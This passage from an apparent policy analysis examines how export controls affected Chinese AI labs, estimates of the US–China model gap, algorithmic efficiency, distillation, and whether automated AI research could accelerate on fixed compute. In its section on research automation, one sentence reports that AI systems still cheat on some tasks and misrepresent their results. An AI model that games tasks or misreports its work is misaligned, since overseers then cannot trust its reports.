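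Accounts differ on how far Huawei replaced Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it used Huawei's Ascend chips to train the new model. According to a Reuters report carried in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, Huawei said only that its chips did part of Flash's training. The South China Morning Post wrote that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training, while Huawei's chips ran the models for customers.

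The shortage did affect prices. DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for Flash, which it blamed on "constraints in high-end compute capacity". It expected to cut Pro's price sharply once Huawei delivered its next systems later in the year.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. Any executive short of chips might say this, and Liang had a wealthy hedge fund behind him. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) had far less money and could not have afforded Anthropic's compute even without export controls. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that the gap with American AI may be widening.

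### How far behind are Chinese models?

How far Chinese models trail American ones depends on the test. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI finds that they have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a gap of four to 14 months, and that every model at the frontier was American. Most of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that these open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed models on the same index since January 2026.

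In tests of hacking skill, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them not public. It estimated the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models from the share of tasks each model solved. V4 Pro scored 800, about the level of GPT-5 from eight months earlier, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a moderately difficult task, that difference gives GPT-5.5 more than 12 times the odds of success. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 had appeared only about two months behind.

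The two models were close on well-known science and mathematics tests. On one set of science questions, V4 Pro solved 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved 96 per cent. On a private test of moving programs from one language to another, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even without meaning to, so the private ones are better evidence. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results. But CAISI is a US agency, not a neutral party, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap, while CAISI's chart showed a growing one.

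Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the newest American models at one kind of web programming, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index that month but had dropped to ninth by September (The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). AISI and CAISI jointly found it well below the leaders at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind overall.

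By late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best American one 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, although Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models. About a month earlier, Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at only 3 per cent on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4 (Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). Such percentages are a poor guide to how far behind Chinese developers are in time, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test.

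| Measured by | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models on a broad index, since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models on the same index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models at hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models on nine tests, April 2026 | About 8 months |
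| Artificial Analysis | Best Chinese and American models on a combined index, November 2026 | 18 points |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek's and Anthropic's LiveBench scores, October 2026 | 2.3 points |

### Did the controls slow China down?

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. By the formula used earlier for the delay from dearer compute, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 20 months behind if compute grows fourfold a year. The observed lag of seven months would fit a developer with a little under half of the leader's compute. Chinese labs therefore seem to have made up for a factor of four or five in some other way. (Alibaba and ByteDance have more compute than the two start-ups, which explains part of the difference.)

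A shortage of compute is the most obvious cause of the seven-month lag. The lag was fairly steady until mid-2026, which fits a one-off delay better than a lasting slowdown. Epoch AI says it held steady because the gap in compute had not changed much either. It thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years and could widen, because American companies are building very large data centres while export controls and weaker domestic chips hold Chinese companies back.

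### Did scarcity make Chinese labs more efficient?

Some observers think the controls partly defeated themselves. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues that they raised costs and uncertainty for Chinese developers, who adjusted with efficient models and better software. Epoch AI's figures for the compute used in training allow a rough check:

| Model | Date of version | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
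|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 136.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵, speculative | 150.0 |

The updated V3 scored almost 11 points more than GPT-4 with a sixth of the compute. If ten times the compute adds 15 points, as Cunningham and colleagues found, GPT-4's methods would have needed about 32 times V3's compute to match its score. Over two years, that is an efficiency gain of 5.7-fold a year. DeepSeek's gain is near the top of the twofold to sixfold range that Bengio and colleagues give for the whole field, but still within it.

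The efficiency of the later Chinese models is harder to dismiss. Qwen3 scored nearly 6 points more than gpt-oss-120b with the same compute, and came within 5 points of GPT-5, which may have used 14 times as much. Some of this may be skill that developers gained from working with fewer chips. It may also reflect tuning to benchmarks or training on the outputs of American models, and the contribution of each can't be determined from the scores. Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 for a similar score, which shows that a developer with plenty of chips can use them inefficiently.

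Even real gains in efficiency do not close the gap if both sides can use them. DeepSeek published its methods, so its American rivals could adopt them and still have ten times the compute. Epoch AI adds that testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, and that the largest advances, including the Transformer design behind today's language models, came from companies that had plenty. It doubts that Chinese labs find better methods faster than American ones do.

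### Or did leaks and copying take away the bite?

DeepSeek's V3 ran on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export rule, and developers could rent better ones abroad for years afterwards. For some Chinese labs, the controls added expense and inconvenience more than they blocked access to chips.

Copying other models through distillation may have helped even more, because it gives a developer some of the benefit of compute that somebody else paid for. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to pass much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on to smaller models, and that MiniMax may have taken 100 billion tokens from Claude. It guesses, with little confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold but not tenfold. Chinese labs seem to have made up for a disadvantage of about that size.

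Distillation has limits. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs and tested them on a set of hard science questions. R1 solved 72 per cent of the questions, a 32-billion-parameter model solved 62 per cent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 34 per cent. Leading developers can also make copying harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, the month after three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of deliberately extracting capabilities from American models. Several Chinese labs deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

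Events in late 2026 partly test whether leaks and copying kept Chinese labs close. If they did, the gap should grow once both become harder. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases because it lost access to advanced chips, and suggests that the gap could reach nine months. A few weeks of second-hand reports can't confirm that explanation, but they fit it better than they fit the claim that efficiency had made the controls irrelevant.

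The evidence suggests that the controls slowed Chinese developers, but by less than the gap in compute alone would imply. Rented chips and copying probably account for more of that difference than efficiency forced by scarcity.

### Why the comparison isn't clean

No similar group of Chinese developers escaped the controls, so nobody can tell how far behind they would have been without them. The Epoch index also lacks a trend from before October 2022 to compare against. ChatGPT appeared the month after the first rule, and American investment in AI then grew enormously, which would have widened the gap in compute even without the controls. Beijing also limited chip imports. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the controls began, so the controls affected DeepSeek late.

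The two groups also affected each other. Chinese labs learned from American models, and American labs could buy chips that might otherwise have gone to China. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the new rental rule would not reduce the company's revenue because so many other customers were waiting. The controls may therefore have sped up American developers slightly while slowing Chinese ones. If so, the gap between them overstates the harm to China.

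### What carries over to a cost that hits everyone

Chinese labs' seven-month lag is a poor guide to what would happen if compute became more expensive for the whole field, because those labs could see which methods worked for the leaders and train on the output of stronger models. If a tax or a shortage held back every leading developer at once, none of them would have a stronger model to copy, so the same loss of compute should slow the frontier by more than it set back Chinese labs.

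Renting chips abroad would help developers only if a single country had imposed the cost, and the Chinese experience suggests they would do it quickly. Malaysia's 3 gigawatts of data center capacity was built within a few years, and BIS took three years to close the gap in its rule.

Developers anywhere can also use lower-precision numbers, activate fewer parameters and work around slow connections between chips, and they would try harder to do so if compute cost more. Most already use such methods because they save money whatever the price of compute, so fewer easy savings would be left if the price rose further.

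Sales of the H200 offer limited evidence that import permits restricted Chinese companies' access to chips more than the higher price did. The companies bought $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter despite a 25 per cent tariff. Hundreds of thousands more chips got as far as Hong Kong but did not reach Chinese data centres because they lacked an import permit.

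## Can better algorithms and automated research replace dearer compute?

If compute became more expensive for everyone, copying efficient methods such as DeepSeek's would not be enough for the leading developers. They would need savings that nobody has found yet, which they could look for with more researchers or AI systems that do research.

### When a higher price prompts invention

John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a rise in the relative price of an input is itself "a spur to invention" of ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that companies gain from cutting any cost, so an expensive input doesn't deserve special attention. But the more a company spends on something, the more it gains by using 10 per cent less of it.

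David Popp tested the idea in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), using American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 11 energy technologies, including solar power and heat pumps. When energy prices rose by 10 per cent, the share of patents in these technologies rose by about 3.5 per cent in the long run, and more than half of that increase came within five years. Inventors also patented more when they had more useful earlier work to build on.

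If AI researchers responded as strongly, doubling the price of compute would lead them to do about 28 per cent more work on saving it. A developer with a fixed budget could buy only half as much compute, so to make up the loss it would need algorithms twice as efficient as it would otherwise have had. Suppose efficiency normally triples every year and the extra work raises that to fourfold. The developer would then need almost two and a half years to catch up. Only the extra efficiency counts, because the developer would have had the rest without the price rise.

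Even that is probably optimistic. Compute already makes up more than half of Anthropic's costs, and at its pace of spending in early 2026 a 10 per cent saving would be worth about $1.8 billion a year. Developers therefore have strong reasons to look for savings at today's prices, and have probably already found the easy ones. The search also uses compute, because AI researchers have to train models to test their ideas, whereas engineers can design a heat pump without burning much oil.

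### Savings that developers spend

Using an input more efficiently doesn't always reduce total use of it. William Stanley Jevons observed in *The Coal Question* (1865) that Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they burned per ton of iron by more than two thirds since 1830, while their total coal consumption had risen tenfold. Iron had become cheaper, so it had many more buyers, a pattern now known as the Jevons effect.

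Whether it happens depends on demand. If *e* is the size of the elasticity of demand for AI work, and the whole saving reaches the customer, then

*new compute use ÷ old compute use = (gain in efficiency)^(e − 1)*

If efficiency doubles and *e* is 0.5, customers ask for 41 per cent more work and compute use falls by 29 per cent. If *e* is 1.5, they ask for 2.8 times as much work and compute use rises by 41 per cent.

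What happened in 2026 looks more like the second case. Anthropic cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent with one new model, and its customers still wanted more than it could supply. But better models also attracted customers, so the lower cost doesn't explain all of the growth in demand.

A lab that learns to train a model with half the compute usually trains a better model or runs more experiments rather than giving up chips. More efficient algorithms therefore don't end a compute shortage, and they can raise rents by making more uses of compute worth paying for.

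### Where the efficiency gains came from

Better algorithms can replace compute only if they keep improving when compute grows slowly. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms for the initial training of language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain in experiments on small models and found less than a hundredth of it (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

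Researchers took a small Transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than half. They also compared the Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one token at a time. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for changes they didn't test (mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of cutting text into tokens) brings the total to about 76 times.

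Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted each design's results to

*error above the minimum = constant × compute^(−α)*

The minimum is the error no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's error therefore falls faster as compute grows, and its advantage over the LSTM increases by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its compute. Its measured efficiency was 7.9 times the LSTM's at reaching an easy target and 29 times at reaching a harder one. Without its post-2017 components, the Transformer had nearly the same α, 0.089, so those components help about equally at every size.

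A further gain comes from dividing compute better between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Google's DeepMind lab found that both should increase by the same factor, about 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas without training any models.

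They then extended both results to the compute of leading models in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. The two changes whose benefits grow with scale account for 88 per cent of the total. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, a gap that may reflect better data, uncounted improvements, or errors in the extrapolation.

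The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The largest test runs used roughly 10¹⁷ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a leading model in 2023. If the true gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain would be from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged. Few researchers have studied how to train LSTMs at scale, so better training settings for them might also narrow the Transformer's lead. In each case, the same two changes still account for most of the gain. But the study stops at 2023 and leaves out the training through practice on problems that has driven much of the progress since.

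### Progress that depends on growing compute

The results suggest that some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from applying more compute to an algorithm they already had. A Transformer with a mixture of experts gains 63 per cent a year in efficiency relative to the LSTM as developers train larger versions of it, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary modern Transformer, so its yearly gain relative to that model is zero.

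Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* works out what this means if compute stops growing, using figures slightly different from those in the paper's latest version. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose by a factor of about 21,400 as compute grew. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen by a factor of only 155, mostly because of the Transformer. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

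A cap on training runs would therefore stay effective longer than its critics expect. Forethought discusses a proposed treaty that limits runs to 10²⁴ operations, and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the cap in a little over four years. If efficiency doubled only every 13 months, that would take about seven years.

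In Whitfill and colleagues' time-horizon model, this evidence favours a delay closer to six months than to three if the price of compute doubles.

However, better data may explain more of the past gains than better algorithms do. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and attributes most of the improvement in initial training to data, though it calls the conclusion that work on the models mattered little naive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that data may account for most of the gain, and warns that some estimates of the rate of progress could change almost tenfold under other assumptions. If data produced most of the gains, expensive compute would slow efficiency gains less than the experiments suggest, and expensive data would slow them more.

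### Would scarcity lead to different algorithms?

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for why better algorithms are more useful at large scale. Developers expected to have much more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would suit it and had little reason to look for ones that made the most of small training runs. By Hicks's argument, if compute stayed scarce for years, they might find algorithms that suit a fixed amount of it. University labs with few chips already do this to some extent.

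The argument is plausible but has little evidence behind it. DeepSeek's efficiency gains stayed within the normal range for the field despite scarce chips. That is a weak test of the argument, because Chinese labs could rent chips abroad and expected to get more.

Scarce compute also makes good algorithms harder to recognise. A method that is 100 times better at large scale may look no better than its rivals, or even worse, in a small test. Forethought points out that once developers have enough compute, even a clumsy first version of such a method would beat a well-tuned older method. Developers with too little compute might test a method as important as the Transformer and discard it.

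### Can more researchers stand in for compute?

A developer could respond to expensive compute by hiring people to plan its experiments more carefully. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to researchers, and developers then use 2 per cent less compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. An elasticity above 1 means the inputs replace each other fairly easily, while zero means research needs them in fixed proportions, just as each car needs one driver.

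Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year, to compare compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute, allowing for lasting differences between companies.

They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they measured compute in operations, but −0.10 when they measured it by the number of experiments the size of a leading training run that it could support. A negative elasticity is impossible under the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

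The practical difference is large. The table assumes that compute and staff initially contribute equally to research, and treats the second estimate as zero.

| | Compute counted in operations | Compute counted in frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | 2.58 | About 0 |
| Research lost if experiment compute halves | 27% | 50% |
| Extra staff needed to make up the loss | 62% | No number is enough |

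In the right-hand column, a developer could keep the same number of frontier-sized experiments by making its frontier model smaller, but the smaller model would itself be less capable.

The results differ because, relative to wages, operations became much cheaper, but leading training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of that size became more expensive. Companies used far more operations per employee, as they would if compute could replace people. But they still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't replace frontier-sized experiments with people.

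Neither estimate is reliable. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which makes a close fit easier to get. The assumption looks doubtful too, because final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024.

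The estimate of 2.58 is sensitive to the choice of data. It falls to 1.49 for the years from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when the researchers calculate compute prices differently. At 0.89, compute and staff are more complements than substitutes. The second estimate stays close to or below zero in every test.

The answer depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Researchers extrapolate from small runs, but results from LSTMs and Transformers show that a single small test can be misleading.

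### AI researchers also need chips

AI systems that do research could make compute less of a limit by supplying ideas, code and analysis faster than people can. Whitfill and Wu note that Google's AlphaEvolve has already found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. That would roughly offset a 1 per cent rise in the price of compute.

But AI researchers run on chips. When compute becomes more expensive, a human researcher's salary stays the same, while an AI researcher costs more to run. Take a lab that spends half of its research budget on experiments and half on staff. Doubling the price of compute raises the cost of the same research by 50 per cent. If AI takes over most of the work, so that staff account for only a tenth of the budget, doubling the price raises the cost by 90 per cent. (These shares are invented.)

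Automated research may still be cheaper overall. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a single leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. A developer that could afford only half that compute would still have far more researchers than the thousands it employs now. The number of experiments it could run would limit its research long before the number of researchers did.

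AI developers report that the automation of research is well under way. Anthropic's AI systems completed 1 per cent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures don't measure how much faster the work goes. AI systems still cheat on some tasks and misrepresent their results, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

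### Could research speed up without more compute?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. If one could happen on a fixed stock of chips, progress would depend less on compute.

Whether automated research can make up for more expensive compute depends partly on λ/β, the time-horizon model's ratio of the gain from more research effort to the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Whitfill and Wu show that if AI can do everything human researchers do and labour can easily replace compute, progress on fixed compute accelerates when λ/β is above 1. If research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, a lack of compute for experiments limits progress however many AI researchers there are. Progress would then accelerate only if new ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, which Whitfill and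 Wu consider implausible.

Estimates of λ/β are close to the threshold. Chan and colleagues cite values between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If λ/β stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But they call the evidence on compute mixed, and say the limited data suggest that such an acceleration is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs.

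Cunningham and colleagues judge that better models do not yet improve research enough for the feedback between them to sustain itself. They describe a test by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. In a single run, the agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding more, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed.

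AI may also be best at the kinds of savings that run out soonest. Agents can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but testing a new model design takes longer and costs more. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, though, it can be made at most twice as fast. Similarly, if training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total compute falls by 45 per cent, and further work on that step can never bring the saving above 50 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of progress that stall when the steps that haven't improved limit further savings.

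Data could be another limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress that an intelligence explosion would need. AI has to become capable of more research tasks, and it has to do more work per unit of compute. Automating more tasks without using compute more efficiently only spreads the same chips across more work, and efficiency gains alone would leave research held up by the tasks that still need people.

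Tadepalli expresses each kind of progress as a return on research effort, where a value above 1 is enough for acceleration. The return is 3.45 for capability, with a plausible range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that draw each input from its range, both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of cases, though he warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations, so the amount of research that AI can do with each chip is more likely to be the limit.

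Neither condition includes the number of chips, so in this model a one-off rise in the price of compute wouldn't determine whether an acceleration happened. It would delay one by leaving a developer with fewer AI researchers. But the model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for training and experiments, which a higher price would also reduce.
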